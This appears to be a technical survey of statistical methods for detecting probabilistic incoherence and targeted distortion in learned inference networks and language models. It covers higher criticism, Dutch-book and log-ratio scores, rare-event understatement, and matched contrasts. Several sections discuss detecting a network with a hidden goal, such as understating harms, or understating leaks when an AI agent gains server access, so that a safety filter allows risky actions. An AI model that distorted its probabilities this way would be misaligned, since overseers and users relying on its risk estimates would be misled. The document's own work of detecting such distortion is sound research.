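Donoho and Jin also work out which distortions are detectable at all. They write the number of shifted tests as n^(1 − β) and the size of the shift as √(2r ln n) standard deviations. As n grows, reliable detection is possible if r exceeds a boundary and impossible if r is below it. The boundary is:

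- β − 1/2 when β is between 1/2 and 3/4
- (1 − √(1 − β))² when β is between 3/4 and 1

Higher criticism reaches this boundary without requiring the values of β or r. The maximum reaches it only when β is at least 3/4, which for 10,000 sets means at most about ten distorted ones. With more than about ten but fewer than 100 distorted sets, higher criticism can detect shifts that the maximum misses. The method that controls the false discovery rate, the expected share of false alarms among the tests it flags, has the same limits as the maximum. Fisher's method, which adds the logarithms of all the p-values, fails throughout this sparse range because so few shifted tests barely change the sum.

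When the shifted tests outnumber the square root of n (100 in the example), the problem is called dense, and much smaller shifts become detectable from their combined effect. *Large-scale inference with block structure* (2019) cites a proof that higher criticism is optimal in this range too.

In the part of the sparse range where r is below one-quarter, the most informative cut-off for detecting a weak shift is twice the size of the shift. Fewer distorted sets reach this cut-off than a lower one, but the number of noise-only sets that reach it falls faster. The intermediate distortion fits this pattern. Its shift is 0.04, and a cut-off of 0.08 gives more standard deviations than one of 0.05. Variation in the size of the shifts also helps. *Optimal Detection For Sparse Mixtures* (2012) shows that reliable detection is possible without a large average shift if the shifted tests vary more than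 the noise does.

The boundary is only a rough guide for tests of realistic size. With ten distorted sets out of 10,000, it corresponds to a shift of about 0.043. A shift of 0.05 is above the boundary, but the maximum would pass 0.088 in only 28% of tests. Donoho and Jin warn that the number of individual tests required becomes enormous near the boundary. For one weak signal above it, they calculate that even ten billion individual tests would be too few for the expected excess to be larger than what noise alone produces.

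### What higher criticism assumes

The theory requires independent tests and a known noise distribution, and an incoherence test may have neither. If the noise in the running example had a standard deviation of 0.021 instead of 0.020, and nothing were distorted, higher criticism would reach about 4 and raise a false alarm. The maximum is less sensitive, and its false-alarm rate would rise from 5% to 12%. The signed mean would hardly change. *Distribution-Free Tests for Sparse Heterogeneous Mixtures* (2013) develops alternatives for unknown noise distributions.

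Donoho and Jin give a real example of how much the noise model matters. They compared the activity of 3,571 genes in two kinds of leukaemia and obtained a higher-criticism score of 6.1. If the noise was independent and normal, the chance of a score this high was about 5 in 100,000. When they estimated the chance by repeatedly shuffling the data, it was about 1 in 100, which is still evidence of a real difference but far weaker.

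They also subtracted the overall average from the scores and divided by the overall standard deviation, to correct for noise that didn't match the theory. This is a sensible precaution, but it would remove most of the evidence for the broad distortion, because that evidence is the shift in the average.

Dependence between sets is a separate problem. One badly wrong answer that appears in ten sets can produce ten large residuals that look like independent findings. Donoho and Jin report that ordinary higher criticism can perform poorly when tests are strongly correlated. A modified version uses the correlations if the tester knows them or can estimate them accurately. A simpler precaution is to build sets that share as few answers as possible.

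### Violations that cancel

Large violations can also disappear from a signed mean because they cancel. This can happen even when every set is badly incoherent.

Costello and Watts (2012), in *Surprisingly Rational*, explain one way it happens in people. In their model, a person estimates a probability by counting remembered cases and misreads each one with a small probability d. The average estimate is then

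P + d − 2dP

where P is the probability the person would give without noise. The noise pulls every answer toward 0.5. With d = 0.05, a probability of 0.10 becomes 0.14 on average. Now consider two expressions that should equal zero:

- P(A) + P(B) − P(A and B) − P(A or B)
- P(A) + P(B and not A) − P(A or B)

The first has two positive and two negative terms, so the contributions of d cancel and the average is zero. The second has one more positive term than negative, so its average is d.

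Costello and Watts tested the first expression on 83 people, who each judged 12 pairs of weather events on a scale from 0 to 100. The average was 0.66, so close to the zero required by probability theory that a tester who saw only the average would have called the judgments nearly coherent. But the standard deviation was 27.1, and in 49% of responses people gave "A and B" a higher probability than they gave A or B alone.

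Zhu and Griffiths (2024), in *Incoherent Probability Judgments in Large Language Models*, tested GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and two sizes of LLaMA-2, all now old models, on 24 pairs of events. The average violation again depended on the balance of positive and negative terms. Zhu and Griffiths prefer a different explanation, in which a forecaster draws N samples and combines them with a prior of strength β centred on 0.5. The average answer is then (Nθ + β)/(N + 2β), where θ is the underlying probability. With N = 8 and β = 1, an expression with one extra positive term averages 0.1, and one with two extra averages 0.2. They acknowledge that their data don't distinguish this explanation from Costello and Watts's.

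A targeted distortion can cancel in the same way. Suppose a network lowers its probability for every harmful event by 0.05, and A and B are both harms. In the first expression, the four shifts add up to zero. In the second, they add up to −0.05. A test for this kind of distortion therefore needs some identities with unequal numbers of positive and negative terms. But ordinary noise also shifts the residuals of those identities, and with d = 0.05 it would roughly offset the distortion. The tester should compare the residuals for harmful questions with those for similar harmless ones, instead of expecting zero.

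The way the residual is defined can make residuals cancel. If a network understates the probability of a harm, the residual is negative when the tester queries the harm directly and positive when that probability is used to compute the implied value. Averaging over both kinds of query set can bring the mean close to zero. The tester can prevent this by choosing the sign for each set so that an understated harm always counts as positive.

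### Signed and unsigned averages in seven language models

Potash (2026), in *Latent Coherence*, compares these summaries on real answers. He tested seven language models on total probability, using questions where the model had to infer an unstated fact from records, such as which of three faults was present given an inspection log. The residual is the log-odds of the direct answer minus the log-odds of the implied one. Near 50%, a residual of 0.1 is about 2.5 percentage points.

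Potash asked some questions in three wordings to separate noise from persistent incoherence. Averaging a residual over three wordings leaves a third of the noise variance. He therefore squared each averaged residual, took the mean over all comparisons, and subtracted a third of the noise variance. The square root of the result is the persistent residual.

| Model | Signed mean | Mean size | Rewording noise | Persistent residual |
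|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | −0.01 | 0.08 | 0.16 | 0.08 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | +0.01 | 0.12 | 0.34 | 0.00 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | +0.08 | 0.15 | 0.30 | 0.27 |
| Grok 4.7 | +0.05 | 0.21 | 0.51 | 0.21 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | −0.11 | 0.26 | 0.50 | 0.28 |
| GLM 5.3 | −0.07 | 0.26 | 0.53 | 0.11 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | +0.14 | 0.37 | 0.64 | 0.35 |

The signed means were all fairly small, but the persistent residual was clearly above zero for four models (GPT, DeepSeek, Gemini and Haiku). Most of it varied from item to item instead of leaning in one direction. Gemini and GLM had the same mean size and similar noise, but when the wording changed, GLM's residuals mostly scattered around zero, while Gemini's stayed away from zero.

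DeepSeek's results most resemble the narrow distortion in the running example. Its median residual was only 0.013, and it was the third most coherent model by mean residual size. But it was consistently wrong on a few items, which put its persistent residual close to Gemini's. These estimates are uncertain because each model had 83 repeated comparisons. DeepSeek's 95% interval runs from 0.10 to 0.40.

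Overall averages also hid large differences between types of question. Gemini's mean size was 0.075 on fault-diagnosis questions with verbal descriptions but 0.64 on similarly worded questions about claims with several linked parts. Haiku's means were 0.11 and 0.80, respectively. Reporting results by topic is therefore a simple way to reveal a narrow distortion. If the ten shifted sets in the running example all belonged to one topic with 50 sets, that topic's mean would rise by 0.03, more than ten standard errors.

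### Averaging the answers before scoring them

A tester can score each query set and then average the scores, or average the answers first and score the result. For unconditional questions, averaging the answers first never gives a higher score.

Averaging a network's answers before scoring them can hide incoherence. The scores are convex, so the score of an average never exceeds the average of the scores. Suppose a network gives 0.45 to both "rain" and "no rain" in one run, and 0.55 to both in another. Each run has a Dutch-book loss of 0.05 per unit of total stake, but the averaged answers are both 0.50 and have no loss. Scores for the product rule are an exception to convexity, because the set of answers that satisfy the rule is curved.

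Averaging repeated answers reduces sampling noise, but it can hide an occasional distortion. If a network lowers a probability by 0.15 in one run out of ten, the average falls by only 0.015. Scoring each run separately would show the full 0.15, but it would also count sampling noise as incoherence. A tester can keep both the individual scores and the score of the average.

Kato (2026), in *Sharp and Stable Label-Free Calibration Certificates from Logical Coherence*, gives an exact account of what averaging loses. A network is calibrated if, for example, events that it gives a probability of 0.70 happen 70% of the time. Kato asks how much miscalibration a tester can prove from the answers alone, without knowing what happened. He imagines a bettor who trades on many sets and assumes the worst possible outcome for each one. The provable miscalibration equals the bettor's best average profit,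 and it depends on what the bettor may look at before choosing a stake:

- With constant stakes, the bettor makes the same bet on a question every time. The profit is the distance from the average answers to the coherent set, so this is the same as averaging first.
- With own-answer stakes, the bet on each question can depend on the network's answer to that question. The profit gives a lower bound on the usual calibration error, which compares each stated probability with how often the event happens.
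- With whole-set stakes, each bet can depend on all the answers in the set. The profit is the average distance from each set to the coherent set. It gives a lower bound on a stricter kind of calibration error, which compares probabilities with frequencies among inputs where the whole set of answers is the same.

Kato's example has a statement A, its negation, and four equally common pairs of answers. The two questions have equal weight, and each stake is at most 1.

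| Answer for A | Answer for "not A" | Sum | Profit with whole-set stakes | Best own-answer bets | Profit with own-answer stakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1/4 | Buy A | 0 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 1.50 | 1/4 | Sell A | 0 |
| 0 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 1/8 | Buy both | 1/8 |
| 1 | 0.25 | 1.25 | 1/8 | Sell both | 1/8 |
| Average | | | 3/16 | | 1/16 |

The average answer is 0.50 for both questions, so constant stakes earn nothing, even though every pair is incoherent. Whole-set stakes earn 3/16. Own-answer stakes earn only 1/16 because the answer for "not A" is 0.50 in both of the first two rows. The bettor wants to buy "not A" in the row where the prices sum to 0.50 and sell it in the row where they sum to 1.50, but can't tell the two rows apart from that answer alone.

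The difference is more than a limitation of the bettor, because the first two rows taken alone could come from a network that is calibrated in the usual sense. If A happened exactly when the network gave it a probability of 1, "not A" would happen half the time, matching the 0.50 the network gave it. A tester who reported the average distance of 3/16 as ordinary miscalibration would claim three times as much miscalibration as the answers prove.

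The whole-set score remains the most sensitive of the three for detecting incoherence, but it is still an average. In the running example it would behave like the mean size, which the narrow distortion raises by only about one standard error. Kato also studies how stable these scores are when answers change slightly, which matters for setting thresholds.

### Kato's study of four predictors

Kato tested four systems that assign probabilities to labels: Jev (a commercial model that chooses between named options), the open-weight model Eikos-4B, the open-weight Qwen3.5-4B model it is built on, and a classifier built on DeBERTa. He used two public data sets, one of news articles with four topics and one of encyclopedia entries with 14 categories. For each text, he asked the system to choose a label and also asked separately about each label and its negation. This gave 12 answers per news article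 and 47 per encyclopedia entry, where he also asked about some combinations of labels.

Kato registered his methods before collecting the main data and calculated a lower bound on calibration error for seven of the eight pairs of system and data set. He collected no main data for the eighth, Jev on encyclopedia entries, because it didn't pass a pilot test. The bounds came from own-answer stakes that could change only gradually with the answer. All seven were above zero, from 0.029 for Jev on news to 0.194 for Qwen on encyclopedia entries. They first rose above zero after between 170 and 1,580 texts, and they were between about half and nine-tenths of the calibration error that Kato estimated using the correct labels.

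Constant stakes did about as well as own-answer stakes. They gave a higher bound on five of the seven pairs, by 0.001 to 0.008, probably because simpler stakes take less data to learn. Kato later ran an unregistered comparison that used the same learning method for both kinds of stake. Own-answer stakes then gave a higher bound on three pairs, by at most 0.008, and the same bound on the other four.

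Most of the miscalibration these tests could detect was therefore a consistent bias in one direction, which a signed mean would also detect. Potash found instead that most of the incoherence varied from item to item. The two studies used different questions and measures, so it isn't safe to assume that either result holds for a new network.

### A violation does not identify the wrong answer

Kato proves that when a test on unconditional questions finds a violation, the answers alone can't show which of them caused it. Adding related questions never raises the lower bound on a chosen question's calibration error unless the tester assumes something about the answers to the other questions.

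Suppose a network gives an average probability of 0.70 to A and 0.49 to "not A". These sum to 1.19, so at least one of them must have a calibration error of at least 0.095, half of the excess over 1. Without a record of what happened, the tester can't tell how the error is divided between them. A may happen 70% of the time, in which case the whole error is in the answer for "not A", or 51% of the time, in which case it is all in the answer for A.

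In the rain example, three overlapping laws suggested that the answer for "rain and wet grass" was wrong. This assumes that a single wrong answer is more likely than several errors that happen to fit the same pattern. The assumption is often reasonable for approximation error but less safe for a hidden goal, which could shift several related answers together.

Potash had exact answers for every item, so he could check whether the direct or the implied answer was more accurate. He compared their errors wherever the two differed by more than 0.5 in log-odds. Gemini's direct answers were usually worse, with an average error of 1.68 against 1.25 for the implied answers. DeepSeek's direct answers were better, with an error of 0.75 against 1.09, and its probabilities for the unstated fact were mostly at fault.

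## Detecting distortions of rare but consequential events

The narrow distortion in the previous section shifted ten residuals by 0.15, so it was easy to find once the tester looked at individual sets. Shifts that large are impossible when a network understates the probability of a rare event. The network can lower a probability of 0.001 by at most 0.001, and most of the scores described so far would barely change, even if the error matters a great deal to whoever relies on the answer.

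### An accident understated a hundredfold

Suppose the correct probability of a serious accident is 0.001, but a network gives 0.00001 for "accident" and 0.999 for "no accident". The answers sum to 0.99901, about 0.001 short of 1. The Dutch-book loss per unit of total stake is about 0.0005, and logarithmic arbitrage is about 0.0008. *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* sets the cut-off for a failure at 0.01, so this pair would pass easily, even though the log-ratio residual, ln(0.00001/0.001), is −4.6.

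The pair would still pass if the network lowered its answer further. As the queried probability approaches zero, logarithmic arbitrage approaches −ln(1 − u), where u is the implied probability, and this limit is only 0.001 here. With a cut-off of 0.01, an understatement can fail this check only if the implied probability is at least about 1%.

*Consistency Checks* also uses a score that allows for the size of the probabilities. It compares the gap with the sampling error of a forecaster who simulates the world n times and counts how often the event happens. If x and y are the answers for a statement and its negation, the score is

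|x + y − 1| / √[x(1 − x) + y(1 − y) + 0.001]

where the final 0.001 prevents division by zero. The accident scores 0.02. The cut-off is the score for answers of 0.50 and 0.60, which is 0.14. At the 99% level, that cut-off allows for the noise of about 330 simulations, and an event with probability 0.001 usually wouldn't happen in any of them.

These distortions can have large practical effects because small risks add up. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) calculates the chance that a behaviour occurs at least once over many queries. If 1,000 independent actions each have a 0.001 chance of causing an accident, the chance of at least one accident is 63%, but the network's answer of 0.00001 per action implies 1%. The error can also change a single decision. If an accident costs $100 million and an action is worth $10,000, the expected loss from the action is $100,000. A safety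 filter using the network's answer would calculate a loss of only $1,000 and allow the action.

A tester can also miss errors about rare outcomes by asking the wrong questions. In *Is Capability a Liability?*, Merrill, Lee and Karger (2026) had up to 28 language models forecast quantities in a strategy game, such as the size of a treasury many turns later. On yes-or-no questions about a single level, more capable models had better Brier scores, with a rank correlation of 0.45. On a score that adds up the Brier score over every possible level, they did worse at the longest horizon, with a correlation of −0.42. The sign also reversed when the researchers derived the yes-or-no answers from the same distributions. The worse score came mostly from the 90th percentile, which more capable models set too high when growth later collapsed. A tester should therefore include some questions about extreme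 levels.

### Asking through intermediate events

Suppose the accident can happen only if a safety valve fails. The network assigns a probability of 0.01 to a valve failure and 0.1 to an accident given a valve failure. Multiplying these gives 0.001 for the accident, a hundred times the network's direct estimate.

The answer for "no accident" implied the same probability of an accident, but less reliably. An error of 0.0005 in that answer changes the implied probability by half, while the same error in the answer for a valve failure changes it by 5%. The network could also pass the complement check by answering 0.00001 for "accident" and 0.99999 for "no accident". To pass the valve-failure check, it would also have to understate the probability of a valve failure or of an accident following one. If an accident could happen without a valve failure, 0.001 would be a lower bound on its probability,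 and any answer below that would still be an evident understatement.

Asking intermediate questions doesn't by itself raise the usual scores. The logarithmic arbitrage for the product rule is still 0.0008, because it depends only on the product, 0.001, and the direct answer, 0.00001. The tester has to use the log-ratio residual or compare the accident probabilities given a valve failure. Dividing the network's direct answer by its probability of a valve failure gives an accident probability of 0.00001/0.01 = 0.001 given a failure, but the network stated 0.1. Treated as two prices for the same event, these have a logarithmic arbitrage of 0.085, well above the cut-off.

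The drawback is that dividing by 0.01 multiplies any error in the direct answer by 100, so small absolute errors now matter. The tester therefore needs to know the network's proportional error on small probabilities.

Engineers who estimate rare failures by simulation face the same problem. For N independent runs, *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) gives the relative standard error of an estimated probability p as

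√[(1 − p) / (Np)]

Estimating a probability of 0.001 to within 10% takes about 100,000 runs, and estimating one of 10⁻⁹ takes about 100 billion. *Subset simulation*, which *SCARCE* (2026) adapts to language models, needs far fewer runs because it multiplies moderate conditional probabilities along a chain of nested events. With nine steps of 0.1 each, about 73,000 ideal independent runs would be enough to estimate 10⁻⁹ to the same accuracy. In practice, drawing runs that satisfy each condition is hard.

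An amortized network can give the conditional probabilities directly, but their errors multiply. If each of nine answers is 20% too low, their product is only 13% of the correct value. If the errors instead scatter independently by about 20% in either direction, the product is typically wrong by a factor of up to about 1.8. Two or three steps are therefore safer than nine.

### How accurate learned estimates are for small probabilities

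The evidence on proportional error is limited, and some of it is discouraging. *SelectPFN* (2026) describes an amortized network that estimates the probability that each variable belongs in a regression model. On tasks with a known exact posterior, its mean absolute error was 0.047 after 25,000 training steps and 0.037 after 100,000. A larger model reduced the error to 0.028, which is 28 times the probability of the accident.

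On a separate set of 10,000 tasks, the average calibration error was below 0.001. This is consistent with the other result because opposite errors can cancel within a group of answers. Neither figure gives the error for answers near 0.001, where absolute errors are probably smaller than average. *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters* (2025) has a similar problem because its groups are coarse. It describes language models as fairly well calibrated for events with less than a 10% chance, but that result would look much the same if a model gave 0.00001 whenever the correct answer was 0.001.

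In *Evaluating Distributional Distortion in Neural Language Modeling*, LeBrun, Sordoni and O'Donnell (2022) measured proportional error directly. They trained a language model on 1.5 million sentences and treated its output as an artificial language in which every sequence has a known probability. They then trained new models on a million sequences from that language and tested them on 500,000 others. The new models underestimated the probabilities of the test sequences, and the rarer the sequence, the larger the underestimate. More training data reduced the underestimation but did not eliminate it.

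Some underestimation was inevitable because the test sequences came from the true distribution. The average log-ratio error over such a sample is minus the Kullback-Leibler divergence, so it is never positive. The increase in underestimation with rarity is more informative. These models calculate the probability of a sequence by multiplying conditional probabilities, so the result also shows how errors can build up along a chain. The models were small by current standards, and they learned to predict text, not posteriors.

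Training can also push answers toward extremes. *Simulation-based inference via telescoping ratio estimation for trawl processes* (2025) warns that neural classifiers often become more confident once their training loss stops improving, and return values near 0 or 1. An answer of 0.00001 may therefore be a side effect of training. In *Correcting Class Imbalance in Prior-Data Fitted Networks for Tabular Classification*, McDowell, Stromberg and Sankar (2026) found that amortized networks in the TabPFN family can classify rare cases poorly, but that moving the decision threshold corrects this very well. They attribute the correction's success to the networks' calibration, so poor decisions about a rare class don't necessarily mean its probabilities are poor.

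None of these studies measured an amortized inference network's proportional error at probabilities near 0.001. A tester would have to measure it on models small enough to solve exactly.

### Weighting violations by their consequences

A tester can give rare harms more weight by scaling the stakes to the harm involved. If the accident does 1,000 times as much harm as a mistake on an ordinary question, and the bettor can therefore stake up to 1,000 units on each question about it, the bettor can force a loss of 0.99. With stakes of up to 1 unit, the bettor can force a loss of 0.10 when the answers for an ordinary statement and its negation are 0.50 and 0.60.

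Every question in the accident set needs the higher cap. If the bettor could stake 1,000 units on "accident" but only 1 on "no accident", the guaranteed profit would fall back to 0.001, because the bettor could hedge only one unit.

Scaling the stakes also scales ordinary error. If the network's usual error on questions about accidents were 0.0005, the weighted score could reach 0.5 without any distortion. This weighting helps a tester decide which violations to investigate first, but it doesn't separate distortion from ordinary error.

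An alternative is to weight proportional errors. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, needed a way to score estimates of probabilities between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁵. If q is the true probability and p is the estimate, their loss is

B(q, p) = ∫ (t − q)(t + ε)^(−α) dt, from t = q to t = p

The small constant ε keeps the loss finite when the estimate is zero. A higher α penalizes underestimates more heavily relative to overestimates, and the two penalties balance at α = 1.5. Multiplying the loss by q^(α − 2) makes it depend almost entirely on the ratio of p to q. An optional rarity premium gives the rarest events even more weight.

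A tester without an answer key could use the implied value as q. With α at 1.5 and ε negligible, the accident scores 16, and a hundredfold overstatement would score the same. An answer of 0.60 with an implied value of 0.50 scores 0.017. Raising α to 2 increases the accident's score to 94 and reduces the overstatement's to 3.6.

The choice of α can change which estimator looks best. Parulekar and Liu found that their low-bias method usually beat the strongest alternative when the penalties were roughly symmetric. When underestimates were penalized much more heavily, the alternative could do better because it tended to overestimate. Similarly, an incoherence score that strongly penalizes understated harm will favour a network that overstates every harm.

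### Violations that change a decision

Reason and colleagues account for consequences differently, by testing whether incoherence changes what someone does. In their setting, a person chooses an action, the model updates on what happens, and the person then acts on the new prediction. To check the original choice, the tester reruns the decision rule, replacing the model's current prediction with the average of its later predictions. If the same action is still best, the model is *action coherent* for that decision.

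They applied this to choosing which data to collect. The best data reduce uncertainty about a target the most, with uncertainty measured by entropy, the average negative logarithm of the probabilities a distribution gives to its own outcomes. Two standard formulas subtract the expected entropy after the update from a starting value:

- The entropy form starts from the entropy of the current prediction.
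- The mutual-information form starts from the entropy of the average later prediction.

The entropy and mutual-information formulas agree if the model is coherent. Otherwise, the starting value in the mutual-information formula varies between candidate designs, so the two formulas can rank them differently. In one regression example, exact inference gave a value of 0.081 for design A and 0.068 for design B. With an approximation that left out the correlation between slope and intercept, the entropy formula gave 0.013 for A and 0.037 for B, while the mutual-information formula gave 0.045 for A and 0.014 for B.

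Reason and colleagues then compared the formulas on 1,000 simulated classification problems, each with ten candidate batches of data. The two formulas chose different batches on 26% to 80% of decisions, depending on which of eight approximate models they used. A third formula, based on the Kullback-Leibler divergence from the current prediction, disagreed with the mutual-information form on only 1% to 20%. Four of the models show how loosely disagreement and its cost follow the incoherence ratio:

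| Model | Incoherence ratio | Decisions with disagreement | Average cost of a disagreement | Error before update |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bayes by backprop | 0.010 | 80% | 0.030 | 0.36 |
| incTNP (amortized) | 0.010 | 26% | 0.0035 | 0.17 |
| Diagonal Laplace | 0.047 | 38% | 0.027 | 0.27 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 0.117 | 54% | 0.056 | 0.48 |

Across all eight models, the average extra error after choosing with the entropy form had a rank correlation of 0.90 with the model's error before the update and only 0.24 with the incoherence ratio. Eight models are a small sample, and for individual disagreements the correlation with error was just 0.21. The entropy form chose the better batch in 37% to 49% of disagreements. Incoherence therefore indicated which models' decisions were vulnerable to change, while the extra error from a changed decision depended mainly on accuracy.

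A tester can apply the same idea to a safety filter. Suppose the filter blocks any action with a probability of harm above 0.0001. The violation for the accident counts, because the filter would allow the action based on the network's direct answer but block it based on the implied value. For another harm, a gap between a queried value of 0.60 and an implied value of 0.50 doesn't count, because the filter blocks the action either way. *Amortized Bayesian Mixture Models* (2025) reports a large error that had little effect. The network's posterior for one data set was badly wrong, but the two hidden states were so far apart that the error barely changed how the model classified observations.

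The filter's result depends on the threshold. At a threshold of 0.01, the understated accident would no longer count, though it would still mislead anyone adding up risks over 1,000 actions. A tiny error would count if it moved an estimate across the threshold. Recording the direction of each change helps, because understating harm would mostly turn blocks into approvals. However, ordinary error can also lean one way, as LeBrun and colleagues found for rare sequences.

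### Matched contrasts

A tester can account for ordinary errors that lean in one direction by comparing query sets where a suspected goal would matter with similar sets where it wouldn't. Suppose the tester suspects that a network favours giving AI systems more access to computers. One set could be about a data leak after an AI agent gains access to a hospital's servers, and the other about the same leak after an outside contractor gains that access. Both sets use the same intermediate events.

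Suppose the mean log-ratio residual over 200 pairs is −0.60 for the AI agent and −0.35 for the contractor. The shared −0.35 may be the usual underestimation of rare events. The remaining −0.25 means the network understates leaks involving the AI agent by a further 22%. If the within-pair differences have a standard deviation of 0.8, the standard error is 0.057, so the contrast is clear even though no single pair would reveal it.

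Merrill and colleagues suspected that more capable models made worse forecasts because the series grew fast and then reversed, and they tested this with a matched control. On simulated epidemics with exponential growth and then a decline, capability and forecast quality had a rank correlation of −0.62. On series with linear growth and the same kind of fall, the correlation was +0.61, so a fall alone could not explain the result. They specified the conditions for the effect before testing real disease data, and found it for measles but not for influenza, where epidemics overshot less. A tester should likewise define the groups before looking at the residuals.

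A difference between the groups can still have an innocent cause:

- **Difficulty.** Leaks involving AI agents may simply be harder to predict. The tester can look for matches on which the network's answers vary by a similar amount when the wording changes.
- **Rarity.** Proportional error may increase as events become rarer, so both groups should cover similar probabilities. The tester should match on the implied value, because a distortion would already have lowered the queried one.
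- **Thin training data.** *Amortized Data Borrowing with Exchangeability-Aware Neural Posterior Estimation* (2026) notes that an amortized approximation is valid only for the range of cases its training simulator covers. In *Amortized Bayesian Mixture Models*, the badly wrong posterior belonged to a data set whose correct parameter values lay in the tails of the prior. A third group, about new technologies that have nothing to do with the suspected goal, would help to test for this.

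Changing a few words can also change the information the network has. When Merrill and colleagues labeled a series as COVID-19 cases, the correlation between models' capability and forecast quality rose from −0.49 to +0.39. Labeling a series as consumer prices during a hyperinflation made no difference. Replacing "contractor" with "AI agent" could similarly affect the answers for reasons unrelated to any goal. Comparing two groups also fails to detect a distortion that affects both equally.

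### Which metrics respond

The table compares the metrics on three distortions, assuming that the related answers remain correct. Numbers in brackets are scores for a single set.

| Metric | Answers of 0.50 and 0.60 for a statement and its negation | One probability of 0.001 given as 0.00001 | Many probabilities of 0.001 given as 0.0008 | Why |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dutch-book loss, total stake capped | Yes (0.05) | No (0.0005) | No | It measures absolute gaps, which are always small for understated rare events |
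| Logarithmic arbitrage | Yes (0.010) | No (0.0008) | No | For an understated rare event, it can't exceed roughly the implied probability |
| Gap relative to sampling error | Yes (0.14) | No (0.02) | No | The cut-off allows for samples too small to contain the event |
| Divergence, implied value first | Yes (0.020) | Weakly (0.004) | No | It weights each log ratio by the event's probability |
| Incoherence ratio | Yes, if the gap appears on updating | Weakly (0.01 in the valve example) | No | It squares the absolute shift, and updates on the model's own predictions rarely include the event |
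| Log-ratio residual | Weakly (0.18) | Yes (−4.6) | Only as a signed mean | It measures proportional error at any probability, including ordinary error |
| Parulekar and Liu's loss, α = 1.5 | Weakly (0.017) | Yes (16) | No (0.025) | It depends on the ratio but gives small proportional errors little weight |
| Dutch-book loss, stakes scaled to harm | Yes (0.10) | Yes (0.99) | Weakly (0.20) | It multiplies the gap by the cost of the event, along with any ordinary error |
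| Changed decisions | Only if the threshold lies between the queried and implied values | Yes, at a threshold of 0.0001 | Only near the threshold | It ignores any gap that leaves the action the same |
| Matched contrast of signed log-ratio residuals | No | No, unless many sets share the distortion | Yes, unless the matched sets share it | It averages out scattered errors and subtracts those common to both groups |

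## Deriving a threshold from approximation error

A metric flags a violation when its score exceeds a cut-off, which a tester can derive from the network's ordinary approximation error. If no answer is wrong by more than e, simple algebra gives the largest violation that this error could produce under each law, but it is harder to find a trustworthy value for e.

### From an error bound to a cut-off

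If each of the network's answers in a linked query set is within e of the exact model's answer, the network's answers can be made coherent by moving each one by at most e, because the exact model's answers are coherent. For unconditional questions, the Dutch-book loss with a capped total stake equals the smallest maximum movement needed to make the answers coherent. The cut-off for this loss is therefore e, however many questions the set contains.

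If a law adds and subtracts k answers, and each of the network's answers is off by at most e, then the residual is at most ke, because the exact answers satisfy the law.

For the product rule, let a and c be the exact answers for "rain" and "wet grass given rain", and let A and C be the network's. Then

AC − ac = A(C − c) + c(A − a)

Each bracket is at most e in size, so the implied value is off by at most (A + c)e, which is at most 2e. The queried joint answer can be off by at most another e, so the residual is at most 3e.

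The same limit applies to the law of total probability. Errors in the two conditional answers shift their weighted average by at most e, an error in the weights adds at most e times the difference between the two conditionals, and the error in the queried answer adds at most e.

The next table applies these limits to the rain network, with e at 0.01.

| Law | General limit | Limit for these answers | Size of the residual |
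|---|---|---|---|
| Complement | 2e | 0.020 | 0.01 |
| Additivity | 3e | 0.030 | 0.03 |
| Product rule | 3e | 0.022 | 0.03 |
| Total probability | 3e | 0.027 | 0 |

Errors of 0.01 could just explain the additivity residual of 0.03, but not the product-rule residual. Such errors can produce only a smaller residual in the product rule, because the error in the probability of wet grass given rain is multiplied by the probability of rain, 0.30. A tester who used 3e as the threshold for every law would therefore fail to flag the product-rule residual.

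Longer identities have looser limits. The harm with nine routes has a ten-term identity, so an e of 0.01 allows a residual of 0.10. The gap in the earlier example is also 0.10, so ordinary error could explain a threefold understatement. If the tester also asks about harm by at least one of the routes, the identity shortens to two terms, the limit falls to 0.02, and the understatement fails the test.

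The cut-off for logarithmic arbitrage must depend on the answers. If the exact answers for a statement and its negation are both 0.50, errors of 0.01 can raise the score to at most 0.0004. If they are 0.01 and 0.99, errors of the same size could make the network return 0 and 0.98, which scores 0.020. The fixed cut-off of 0.01 in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* would be 25 times too high for the first pair and half the required height for the second.

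These limits cover approximation error only. Sampling noise adds to them, and a tester has to estimate it separately from repeated runs.

### Why ratios need their own limits

Dividing one answer by another can turn small errors into a large one. Suppose a network gives 0.02 for the probability of A and 0.01 for "A and B", and each answer could be off by 0.005. The implied probability of B given A is 0.50, but the exact value could be anywhere from 0.005/0.025 = 0.2 to 0.015/0.015 = 1.0, so the network's direct answer for B given A could be right if it falls anywhere in that range.

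In general, an implied conditional can be off by up to e(1 + c)/A, where c is the exact conditional and A is the network's probability for the condition. In the earlier storm example, the direct and implied probabilities of a flood given the storm differ by 40 percentage points. But the storm has a probability of only 0.001, so errors of about 0.0002 in each answer can explain the difference.

A limit on proportional error works much better here. Suppose the logarithm of every answer is within r of the logarithm of the exact answer. Multiplying answers adds their logarithms, so the log-ratio residual for the product rule is at most 3r. The residual for a whole and its parts is at most 2r, however many parts there are, because if every part is within a given factor of its exact value, so is their sum. The harm with nine routes has a log-ratio residual of ln(0.05/0.15), or −1.10, so ordinary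 error could explain it only if r were at least 0.55.

The two kinds of limit aren't interchangeable. An e of 0.01 implies no limit on the proportional error of an answer near 0.001. Each law therefore needs its own threshold, in the units of the score used to test it.

### Measuring the error against reference answers

The most direct way to estimate e is to build models small enough to solve exactly and measure how far the network's answers are from the correct ones. This leaves the error unmeasured on larger models, and sometimes on small models of a different kind.

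*When Do GFlowNets Learn the Right Distribution?* (da Silva, Alves et al., 2025) found errors that more training could not remove. It studied generative flow networks that build graphs one edge at a time, using a graph neural network to choose each edge. The graph neural network can't distinguish certain positions in a graph, so it has to give equal probability to edges that look identical to it. In each of four test cases, there were two possible finished graphs, with target probabilities of 0.1 and 0.9. The network gave each graph 0.5 throughout training, so both probabilities were wrong by 0.4. When the network also received a description of the graph each edge would produce, it learned the right probabilities. A tester who estimated e only on graphs without such identical-looking edges would have missed this error.

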